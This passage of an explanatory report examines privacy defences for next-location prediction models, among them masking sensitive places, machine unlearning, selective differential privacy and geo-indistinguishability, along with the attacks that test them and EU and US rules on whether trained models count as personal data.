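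GETNext therefore seems to have collapsed mainly because the dataset was small and the setup was unsuitable. PLP shows that a model can learn general movement patterns under a stronger guarantee, and the Porto results suggest that more data helps a great deal. Training GETNext on the larger Tokyo dataset, with bigger batches and a proper privacy accountant, would be a clearer test. Even if that worked, a shared model with strong user-level privacy still couldn't store Nadia's home or her weekly appointment, so personal recommendations would have to rely on the history her phone supplies.

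## Does it help to remove or blur only the sensitive places?

Protecting only the sensitive places stops some attacks and makes the model only modestly less useful, but it often leaves clues to what is missing. Cai and colleagues stopped attackers from extracting people's most visited places in almost all cases, and the model lost about 10% of its usefulness. They found no way to hide the full set of places each person had visited without losing too much usefulness.

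Protecting only the sensitive places is attractive because people consider some of their movements more private than others. Nadia may be happy for the app to know her cafés, since that helps it suggest new ones, but not her home or her clinic. DP-SGD treats every check-in alike, so most of the accuracy she loses comes from protection she didn't ask for.

### Deleting records before training

The simplest method is suppression. The developer deletes sensitive check-ins before training or replaces them with a mask, a placeholder that stands for any hidden place. Nadia's Tuesday then becomes "home, gym, café" or "home, gym, café, [hidden]". The model can't memorise a clinic visit it wasn't trained on, so suppression doesn't need noise or ε.

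Deleting a visit can also teach the model a trip that never happened. If Nadia goes from the café to the clinic and then to a pharmacy, deleting the clinic makes it look as if she went straight from the café to the pharmacy. Masking the clinic instead avoids this, but it shows that she went somewhere she wanted to hide.

### Removing someone's data after training

Suppressing sensitive places in the training data does not help someone who asks for deletion after the model has been trained. Machine unlearning tries to handle such requests by removing the influence of particular records without retraining the whole model.

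One approach, SISA, splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model for its shard. Yonekura, Ozeki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MobText-SISA* with 5,193 trip records from Japanese taxis for people who need care. Their models predict how long a pickup will take. Errors generally grew with the number of shards because each model had less data. Spreading similar trips across the shards led to smaller errors than splitting the data at random.

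With that solution, deleting all of one person's data takes a lot of computation. Nadia's weekly trips to the clinic resemble one another, so the method would put them in different shards. With eight shards and eight or more such trips, the developer might have to retrain every model to remove them.

*TraceHiding* (Faraji and Papagelis, 2025) avoids retraining by adjusting a copy of the trained model so that its outputs move away from the original's on the deleted trips and stay close on the others. Each deleted trip has an importance score ξ between 0 and 1, based on properties such as its length and variety, and the push to forget it is proportional to e^ξ − 1. This weighting is meant to keep the model from forgetting common knowledge, such as how people drive along a motorway. But the lowest-scoring trip gets no push, and a short trip to a clinic could score low and still be very private.

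They tested the method on models that name the person who made a trip, and left next-location prediction to future work. These are the results after deleting 10% of users, averaged over several kinds of model:

| | Rome taxis | GeoLife (Beijing) | New York check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted trips still linked to the right person, full retraining | 12% | 17% | 20% |
| Deleted trips still linked to the right person, TraceHiding | 10% | 30% | 31% |
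| Test accuracy, full retraining | 21% | 49% | 74% |
| Test accuracy, TraceHiding | 19% | 57% | 73% |

TraceHiding was about 40 times faster than retraining. It also made the model forget far more than continued training on everyone else's data did, after which the model still recognised 88% of the deleted New York trips. But when only 1% of New York users had their data deleted, the model still linked 49% of their trips to them after TraceHiding.

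The retrained models identified the right person for 20% of the deleted New York trips. This is odd, because a model retrained without any of a person's trips has no examples labelled with their name and should almost never predict it. Some of those people's data may have stayed in the training set.

The membership inference test has a similar problem. Faraji and Papagelis report the distance between the attack's AUC and the 0.5 expected from guessing. On the New York data, this distance was 0.44 after TraceHiding and 0.38 after full retraining. An attack that does so well against a model that never saw the deleted trips is probably detecting something other than leftover traces of them. These tests show that TraceHiding greatly changes the model's behaviour, but they don't establish that the data are gone.

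Real deletion requests are also smaller and more urgent than those simulated in earlier tests. *ERASE* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in recommenders, criticises those tests for removing up to 5% of the data at once. Companies often retrain weekly or monthly anyway, so unlearning is most useful for small requests that arrive between retrainings. If training takes a day, a 40-fold speed-up still leaves 36 minutes of work per request, whereas *ERASE* aims for seconds or minutes.

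Removing data from graph-based models is even harder, because each node's information spreads to others. Guo (2025), in *Spatio-Temporal Graph Unlearning*, notes that erasing one node with existing methods takes nearly as much computation as full retraining, and proposes dividing the graph into smaller parts. *Unlearning on Spatio-Temporal Graphs through Subgraph Virtual Edge Reconstruction* (2026) adds that even retraining does damage, because removing nodes fragments the graph and distorts the features of the remaining nodes.

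### Training twice

Selective differential privacy protects the details that a rule, called a policy function, marks as sensitive, and lets the model learn freely from the rest. Its guarantee has the same form as that of ordinary differential privacy, but the two datasets it compares differ only in sensitive details. For example, Nadia's nine o'clock stop might be the clinic in one dataset and a different clinic in the other, with everything else the same.

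Shi, Shea and colleagues (2022), in *Just Fine-tune Twice*, developed a way to do this for language models:

1. Mask the sensitive details and train the model normally on what is left.
2. Train it further on the original data, using DP-SGD.

The model learns most of what it needs in the first step, so the noise in the second does less harm. When Shi and colleagues tested the method on customer-service conversations, it worked best when it masked few words. Perplexity (lower is better) was 4.96 without privacy, 8.31 with DP-SGD alone and 6.09 with their method when it masked 2.7% of the words. Masking 22% raised perplexity to 8.80, which eliminated the advantage over DP-SGD alone, but this was still much better than the 17.75 of a DP-SGD model that used the same special markers.

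Shi and colleagues explain that the ε of selective differential privacy can't be compared with an ordinary ε, because the two definitions protect different things. For example, we can't say whether ε = 1 under the selective definition is stronger or weaker than ε = 2 under the usual one.

The guarantee also depends on finding every sensitive detail before the first step, because that step adds no noise. Shi and colleagues planted "My ID is 341752" ten times and made their detector miss it. The model memorised the number much more strongly than when the detector caught it. Adding a little noise to the first step largely prevented this. In a location app, a detector that doesn't recognise Nadia's clinic as medical would miss all her Tuesday visits.

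### Replacing a place with one nearby

Geo-indistinguishability, introduced in *Geo-Indistinguishability* (2012), blurs a location instead of hiding it. A random procedure K reports a point near the true one, and for any two true locations x and x′ and any set S of possible reports,

$$\Pr[K(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon\, d(x,x')}\,\Pr[K(x') \in S]$$

where d is the distance between them. Nearby locations produce similar reports, so an attacker can hardly tell them apart. Distant ones can produce very different reports, so the attacker may still learn which part of town someone is in.

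The usual procedure draws the reported point z from the planar Laplace distribution, which *Geo-Graph-Indistinguishability* (2020) gives as

$$\Pr[K(x) = z] = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\pi}\, e^{-\varepsilon\, d(x,z)}$$

Under this formula, the average shift is 2/ε.

Here ε has a unit, because multiplying it by a distance must give a plain number. Cai and colleagues used values of 0.01 and 0.05 without stating the unit. It must be per metre, since they set the protected radius at 400 metres, and 0.01 per kilometre would move people an average of 200 kilometres. Their two settings then mean:

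| ε per metre | Average shift | Largest ratio for places 100 m apart | Largest ratio for places 400 m apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 200 m | 2.7 | 55 |
| 0.05 | 40 m | 148 | About 485 million |

The ratio is how many times more likely a report can be from one place than from the other. *Location Privacy in Conservation* (2019) describes the guarantee as making a person's location indistinguishable, at a level ℓ, from any other point within a radius r. Here ℓ equals εr. The amount of protection depends heavily on that level, and at ε = 0.05 there is practically none between places 400 metres apart.

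Repeated visits weaken the protection further, as *Geo-Indistinguishability* shows for longer location traces. If a developer drew a new shift for each of Nadia's 50 nights at home, with ε = 0.01, the average of the 50 reported points would typically be only about 30 metres from her door. Using the same shift every night avoids this, but then the model learns one false home close to the real one.

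### Results against the four attacks

Cai and colleagues tested selective protection on GETNext with the Foursquare data. They tested the two-step method against all four attacks, and geo-indistinguishability only against the attack that extracts the most visited place. For each attack, they first protected nearly all the information it targets, then only a random subset of about 30%.

| Attack | Protecting nearly everything | Protecting a random subset |
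|---|---|---|
| Extracting the most visited place | Success fell from about 30% to 1%, with about 10% loss of utility | Success fell sharply for the chosen places, with negligible loss |
| Extracting a route | All defences worked well | All defences worked well |
| Membership inference for a place | The attack still found up to 20% of members at a 10% false-positive rate, with a large loss | About 20% loss |
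| Membership inference for a trip | Large loss | Effective for the chosen trips, with a small loss |

Cai and colleagues don't say whether the 10% and 20% losses are relative or in percentage points. If utility means top-10 accuracy, which was 71% without a defence, a 10% loss would reduce it to 64% (relative) or 61% (percentage points), and a 20% loss to 57% or 51%.

Hiding one favourite place per person has a fairly small effect on the model's performance because the model can still learn from the rest of each trip. Hiding every pair of user and place means masking almost the whole dataset, so the model has little left to learn from in the first step. Protecting whole trips is easier when only a few need protection, since the model can still learn the same habits from the person's other trips.

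Cai and colleagues chose the subsets at random, so these losses in accuracy may not apply to the places people would choose. Nadia might select only her home and her clinic, far fewer than 30% of the places she visits. But her home appears in many of her trips, and losing it could reduce the accuracy of the model's predictions more than losing several cafés.

The fall from 30% to 1% also covers only exact matches. Cai and colleagues found that GETNext was better at predicting a place within 400 metres of the hidden one with geo-indistinguishability than with the two-step method. They present this as an advantage because the recommendations stay useful, but it also leaks information. An attacker who extracts the shop next door to Nadia's home learns roughly where she lives.

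### Guessing what is missing

The main objection to protecting only sensitive places is that a person's other records can reveal the hidden one. If Nadia's data shows a café at 08:10 and a pharmacy at 10:00, and the only place between them where people usually spend an hour is a clinic, deleting the clinic hides very little. Long and colleagues found a similar problem in trained models. Resetting what a model had learned about a place left traces of it in what the model had learned about other places on the same trips. Unlearning can have the same weakness. In examples from *Pre-training for Recommendation Unlearning* (2025), removing one item lowered its score to that of an item the user had never chosen, but similar items still scored high enough to be recommended. If an app unlearns the clinic but keeps recommending physiotherapists, an observer can still guess what kind of place the user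 visited.

In *Can Knowledge of Demographics and Privacy Parameters Break Location Privacy?* (2026), Schneider, Nanayakkara and colleagues measured how much outside knowledge helps an attacker infer the true place behind a blurred location. Their attacker sees one blurred location, draws a circle around it and picks the most likely place inside. The attacker may know the privacy parameter ε, the places on the map, how people typically spend their day, and the target's age or other characteristics.

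Suppose Nadia's reported position at nine on a Tuesday is 50 metres from a bookshop and 100 metres from the clinic, with ε = 0.01. Based on distance alone, she is 1.6 times as likely to be at the bookshop as at the clinic. But if people are ten times as likely to be at a clinic as at a bookshop at that hour, she is about six times as likely to be at the clinic.

Schneider and colleagues tested the attacks on 55,650 simulated locations in New York, based on real people's time-use diaries, and on over 300,000 home addresses of voters in North Carolina. They report that attackers correctly identified almost 50% of places at ε = 0.1. The table shows how often the attack with all the types of knowledge was right when they were choosing which characteristics to use:

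| ε per metre | Simulated New York locations | North Carolina homes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 27% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 42% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 97% |

They describe ε = 0.1 as a blur of about 50 metres. Under the planar formula, the average shift is 20 metres, so 50 metres is closer to the upper end of the range. The first two rows use the same ε values as Cai and colleagues. The attacker usually failed at 0.01, but at 0.05 they identified more than a quarter of the New York locations from a single report. These rates don't carry over directly to Cai and colleagues' attack, because their attacker sees only the model's predictions.

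Attackers benefited most from knowing the map and people's typical movements when they also knew ε, because they could then search an area of the right size. Schneider and colleagues therefore advise against disclosing ε. This seems a weak safeguard, since many apps would use the same value for everyone, and an attacker could install the app and measure it. Knowing the target's characteristics didn't improve the attack's results overall, though it helped for some groups, such as students on weekdays.

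People in rural areas were easier to locate because there were fewer places to choose from. Shifting a location by 200 metres might leave hundreds of candidates in Manhattan but only one clinic in a village. Schneider and colleagues describe earlier mechanisms that adjust the amount of blur to the number of people and places nearby.

None of these attacks violates the mathematical guarantee, which limits only how much the report adds to what the attacker already knew. If the map and the time of day already suggest that the user is at the clinic, the attacker can still make that guess even if the report is perfectly private.

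### Taking recent movements into account

One response is to include a person's recent movements in the guarantee. Chen, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Context-Aware Metric Differential Privacy for Vehicle Trajectory Data*, protect a vehicle's current location together with its previous ones. They measure the distance between two possible histories, A and B, as

$$D(A, B) = d(a_0, b_0) + w_1\, d(a_1, b_1) + w_2\, d(a_2, b_2) + \dots$$

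where a₀ and b₀ are the two possible current locations, a₁ and b₁ the ones just before them, and so on. Each w is a weight that sets how much protection that earlier location gets. An optimisation program then chooses the probability of each false location so as to keep the service as useful as possible. If a car is driving south-west, for example, reporting it slightly further south-west may barely change the estimated distance to a petrol station, while the same shift could cause a large error for a car going the other way.

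On taxi data, this reduced the average loss of usefulness by at least 15.6% in Rome and 4.9% in Porto, compared with existing methods at the same ε. But the same ε allows more leakage here. Suppose two possible current locations are 100 metres apart, the previous ones are 300 metres apart, and the weight is 0.5. The combined distance is 250 metres, so at ε = 0.01 one history can make a report 12 times as likely as the other, compared with 2.7 times under ordinary geo-indistinguishability. Any method that meets the ordinary condition also meets the new one, but a method that meets the new one may not meet the ordinary one, so some of the gain may come from a looser requirement.

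Chen and colleagues limit what a report reveals about earlier stops, which matters if Nadia was at the clinic ten minutes ago. But the limit applies to a single report, and a next-location model trains on long series of them. It also does not reduce what the attacker already knows about maps and routines.

### Who decides what is sensitive?

Protecting whole categories of places, such as clinics and places of worship, could miss sensitive visits because sensitivity often depends on the person. *ERASE* gives the example of a recommender removing alcohol from the history of someone with an addiction. The equivalent in a location app might be a bar that is harmless in almost everyone else's history. Shi and colleagues faced the same problem with text, where "What are you going to do about the custody of the kids?" reveals a divorce without naming anyone. Their broadest detector masked up to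 46% of the words to catch such cases. Masking half of everyone's stops would leave a location app with little data for training.

Users could decide for themselves which interactions to share with the server, as in the recommender described in *Federated Learning and Unlearning for Recommendation with Personalized Data Sharing* (2026). The rest never leave the device. If users later withdraw shared interactions, the system also tries to remove the influence of that data from the model. This suits Nadia if she knows what her data shows, but she may not realise that her pharmacy visits reveal the clinic. Her list of sensitive places would also be very useful to an attacker, so it should stay on her phone.

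A user can remove her home only from her own records. If her partner lives at the same address and shares their movements, the model still learns about that home.

### When the gap gives it away

Hiding only the sensitive places can itself reveal information. If an app masks only those places and Nadia's location is masked every Tuesday at nine, an attacker can infer that she has a regular appointment she wants to hide. Selective differential privacy doesn't necessarily prevent this, because it can hide which sensitive place she visited without hiding that she visited one. Unlearning can also expose the place it removes, since someone who queries the model before and after her deletion request could look for the place whose score dropped.

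A developer could add decoys by masking some ordinary stops too. If 5% of stops are sensitive and the developer also masks a random 20% of the others, only about 21% of the masks hide something sensitive. But random decoys change from week to week, so the clinic would still stand out because it would be missing every Tuesday. Convincing decoys would have to be places the app always hides, such as one of Nadia's regular cafés, so the app would lose some of the information she was happy to share.

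## Do the experimental results apply to deployed services?

The experiments show what an attacker can learn from a next-location model with the right access, but not how many real services give anyone that access. In all the attacks on next-location models described so far, researchers trained the target models themselves. An ordinary user of a location app probably couldn't carry out most of these attacks, but the company's own staff could carry out many. Under European data protection law, the staff's ability to do so is a factor in whether a model counts as personal data.

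### What each attack needs

| Attack | Confidence scores | Target's user ID | Known location | Similar data for shadow models | Shared updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting the most visited place | Helpful but not essential | Yes | No | No | No |
| Extracting a route | Yes | Yes | Starting place | No | No |
| Completing a route without an ID | Yes, or a full ranking | No | Home, or the first few hours | No | No |
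| Membership inference for a place | For that place | Yes | The suspected place | Yes | No |
| Membership inference for a trip | For each stop | Yes | The whole trip, with times | Yes | No |
| Model inversion | For the current location | Access to their personal model | Current location | No, but a rough idea of their habits helps | No |
| Gradient inversion | No | No | No | No | One person's gradient |
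| Finding visited places in decentralised training | No | No | No | Yes, from public check-ins | A model or its predictions |

An ordinary user sees a short list of suggestions for their own account, so they can't run attacks that need someone else's ID unless the app lets anyone submit one. Kouam and colleagues assume an attacker who uses the model's standard prediction interface, for example by entering someone's workplace and seeing where the model predicts they will go next. An app user might manage that, but the audit measured success by the right answer's position in the model's full ranking, and a short list would usually leave that answer out.

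A business customer might get more. Cai and colleagues imagine an advertiser querying the model through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software use a service) hosted by a company like Foursquare or Yelp. They assume this kind of access and don't describe either company's actual products. For the attacks to work, the API would have to accept the ID of someone like Nadia, let the customer make up her current location, and return scores or at least a ranking. An API that returned cafés near a map position, without taking a user ID, would reveal very little about her in particular.

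A business that wants to know where Nadia goes may also find it easier to buy the information. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, finalised an order against the data broker Gravy Analytics, which it alleged had sold lists of people who had visited healthcare facilities and places of worship (FTC, 2025). Models could become more attractive to such buyers as location data gets harder to buy. A handful of US states have banned the sale of precise location data, with limited exceptions, according to the law firm Proskauer's review *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026).

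Insiders are the most plausible attackers for the query-based attacks, but an employee who can read the check-in database doesn't need to attack the model. The attacks therefore matter most when the company has deleted the check-ins or restricted access to them more tightly than access to the model.

For systems that keep data on phones, the service is the likely attacker, because it receives model updates during normal training. In decentralised training, the attacker could be another user.

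Companies could answer many of these questions by testing their own live models, as Carlini and colleagues did with Google's Smart Compose. A similar test of a large map service would provide better evidence of current risks than another experiment on old check-in data.

### How the test data may bias the results

The public datasets differ from a company's records in ways that could make the measured risk too high or too low:

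| Test data | Why it may overstate the risk | Why it may understate the risk |
|---|---|---|
| New York check-ins, 2009–2013 | Few people went to each place, so each person stands out | People chose what to record and may have left out private visits |
| Campus WiFi, 2019 | The attacker had only about 150 buildings to choose from | Students with similar timetables may be harder to tell apart |
| Phone-network records from Shenzhen and Shanghai | In Shenzhen, filling gaps with inferred homes and workplaces made people look more regular | An antenna's area may be too large to distinguish a clinic from the café next door |

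The age of the check-ins probably matters less than how apps collected them. People still go home at night and return to the same cafés, but many phones can now record locations in the background. The Foursquare training data had about 48 check-ins per person, whereas a phone that recorded its location every half-hour would produce 17,520 records in a year.

This difference in scale could change the results in either direction, because a large company has data on more people and longer histories for each of them. Training on millions of people makes any one of them less distinctive, but a longer history gives the model more chances to learn that person's habits.

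Outside researchers can't easily get better data to test whether the experimental results apply to deployed services. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Breaking Data Silos* that access to real trajectories typically requires a confidentiality agreement, and that most published studies don't release their data. They add that the familiar public datasets often cover few cities and short periods, with long gaps between records.

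### Mobility foundation models

A mobility foundation model learns from several cities at once so that it can serve all of them. Yuan and colleagues developed one called MoveGCL, using data on about 818,000 people in six US cities. It describes each place by the kinds of business there, its position within the city and how busy it is, instead of by an arbitrary ID. This helps the model transfer between cities. MoveGCL doesn't use user IDs either, so an attacker couldn't ask about Nadia by her ID and would have to start from places she is known to visit.

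MoveGCL lets organisations train the same model in turn without sharing their data. Suppose a company in Seattle has trained the model and passes it to one in Atlanta:

1. The Atlanta company takes the times from one of its own trips and picks a starting place in Seattle.
2. The old model fills in the remaining places, which produces a synthetic Seattle trip.
3. The company trains a new version on real Atlanta trips and synthetic Seattle ones. A penalty keeps the new version's predictions for the Seattle trips close to the old model's.

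This works about as well as training on everything together. In Seattle, the model's first prediction was right 32.4% of the time, compared with 32.2% for joint training.

Yuan and colleagues say the method ensures "full privacy preservation", but their tests don't establish that. In one, they compared generated trips with real ones, counting the stops where time and place matched exactly. For over 95% of the generated trips, no real trip matched more than half the stops. But a ten-stop trip that correctly showed Nadia at home in the morning and at the clinic at nine could still be among that 95%.

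They also ran a membership inference test, in which classifiers were right only about 50% of the time. The classifiers' input was how closely each generated trip resembled the real trip used to prompt it, without the model's confidence scores, which the likelihood-ratio attack relies on. This attack failed, but a stronger one might succeed.

The third test estimated ε by training with and without selected trips and comparing the output. Yuan and colleagues report an ε of roughly 1 to 2 for 75% of the trips, without any added noise. But differential privacy has to hold for every trip, and some seem to have been much more exposed. In New York, the median was 0.71, the 75th percentile was 2.0 and the mean was 3.4, so the most exposed quarter must have had an average ε of at least 10. These estimates are also based on one kind of output, so a different attack could reveal more.

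The training sample may also have made MoveGCL look safer than a commercial version would be. Yuan and colleagues trained it on 120,000 trips from each city, or 720,000 in total, which is less than one per person. The full data contained about 70 trips per person. If a company used all of them, its model could learn far more about individual routines.

Yuan and colleagues have released their models, so limits on outputs and queries can't protect the people in the training data. The next organisation in the chain also needs to know where trips of each length started in the earlier cities. If only one person made a trip of an unusual length, that information could reveal where it began.

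### Language models trained on people's movements

A language model fine-tuned on location histories could store them in its parameters. The audit by Kouam and colleagues didn't cover such models, and no later published study seems to have tested them.

There is good reason to expect leaks, because fine-tuning data such as "user 1042, Tuesday, 09:00, clinic" is much like the planted secrets that Carlini and colleagues recovered. The canary test would be easier to apply here than to an ordinary next-location model, because a developer could add invented user codes and appointments to the text and check whether the model later assigned them higher probabilities than alternatives. But a low score for invented records wouldn't show that real routines were safe, for the reasons given in the audit.

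### Is a trained model personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. If a trained model contains such information, the company needs a legal basis for keeping and using it, and people may have a right to have their data erased from it. The GDPR doesn't apply to an anonymous model, but it still applies to the personal data that users send with their queries.

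The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which helps national authorities apply the GDPR consistently, considered when an AI model counts as anonymous at the Irish authority's request. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) states that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and that authorities should assess each model individually. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of someone extracting personal data from it, or obtaining such data through queries, must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data. Authorities must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

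This standard is stricter than most of the experiments in several ways:

- An average success rate is not enough, because the chance must be insignificant even for the most exposed person.
- Authorities should consider direct access to the model, so hiding its confidence scores can't be the whole defence.
- Passing a test is evidence only against the attack that the company tested.

The company itself also counts as a possible attacker, and it may hold the data needed for shadow models even if outsiders can't get it. The EDPB accepts that a model available only to employees may need different tests from a public one. It also accepts that the cost and time of an attack matter, but extracting someone's favourite place with 50 queries costs almost nothing.

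A company would find it difficult to argue that a model is anonymous if it stores numbers for each user ID. Under the EDPB's opinion, a model can't be anonymous if it is designed to provide personal data from its training when asked about a specific person. The EDPB also treats statistical inferences about people as personal data that someone might obtain from a model, even when the inferences are inaccurate. This weakens the argument that a model is anonymous because it predicts Nadia's next stop and doesn't repeat her old ones.

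A model like PLP, which uses no user IDs and applies differential privacy to each person's whole history, has a much better case. The EDPB lists differential privacy among the measures authorities should consider, but no single measure is decisive. The outcome would also depend on the size of ε and whether the training met the guarantee.

Location histories raise a further problem because they mix ordinary stops with sensitive ones. The opinion cites an EU court ruling on data collected together, where the sensitive items can't be separated from the rest at the time of collection. If such a set contains even one sensitive item, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies. The EDPB doesn't work out what this means for AI models, but if Nadia's clinic visits count as health data, a company may also need to meet the stricter rules for her café visits.

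If a company trained its model unlawfully, an authority can order it to retrain the model or, where proportionate, erase it. Another company that acquires the model is expected to check where the data came from. But if the original company can prove the model is anonymous, the unlawful training shouldn't prevent later use of the model. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to claim anonymity, but the EDPB says asserting it is not enough.

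### US orders to delete models

In the United States, the FTC has gone further in some cases and ordered data brokers to delete products built from location data. Its *Decision and Order* against Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel covers "any model, algorithm, or derived data" developed even partly from locations collected without proper consent. The companies had 60 days to delete the data and 90 days to delete the products. The law firm Davis+Gilbert reports that a similar order requires another broker, Mobilewalla, to delete its data products.

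These orders have exceptions. Gravy could keep a model if it obtained records of people's consent within 90 days, or if it made both the data and the model non-sensitive or impossible to link to a particular person. Replacing Nadia's name with a code wouldn't meet the second condition if someone could still connect the model's predictions to her. That condition therefore depends on the same technical evidence as the European test.

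The orders also exempt coarse locations, such as an area with a radius of at least 1,850 feet (about 560 metres). MoveGCL's map squares are 500 metres across, so they are more precise than that example.

A more recent order places fewer limits on models. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which settled the FTC's case against the broker Kochava, requires the company to make its past location data non-sensitive or impossible to link to individuals, unless it has records of consent. It doesn't mention deleting models trained on that data. It bans Kochava from selling or sharing sensitive location data, whereas the Gravy order also bans using such data in the company's own products. According to Proskauer, a separate private settlement in November 2025 does restrict Kochava's use of data for machine learning.

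These orders bind only the companies they name. They would not require a location app to delete its model if its users had agreed to the collection and use of their data.

### When the data are gone but the model remains

Suppose a company deletes Nadia's check-ins after a year, as its privacy policy requires, but keeps the model trained on them. The extraction attacks still work as well, because they only query the model. Membership inference becomes harder for an insider, who can no longer train shadow models on the original records unless someone kept a copy.

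Cai and colleagues say that a company may violate the GDPR if it deletes a user's check-ins but keeps a model trained on them. Under the EDPB's test, this depends on whether someone could still obtain the user's data from the model. If they could, the company still has a copy of that data in the model.

The simplest improvement would be to delete the numbers stored for Nadia's user ID as well. This should stop queries that use her ID without making other users' recommendations worse. It may not remove everything the model memorised about her, because training on her trips also changed the parameters that all users share, and the audit found strong memorisation even in models without user IDs. Removing the rest would require retraining or machine unlearning.

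Deletion is harder still with a model like MoveGCL, which passes between organisations. If Nadia lives in Seattle and asks for her data to be removed after companies in Atlanta and Los Angeles have trained the model, the Seattle company can't remove her influence from the later versions by retraining its own. The other companies trained on synthetic Seattle trips generated by a model that had learned from her data, and the method is designed to preserve what earlier versions learned. Every company after Seattle would also have to repeat its training, which is possible only if they have all kept their data.
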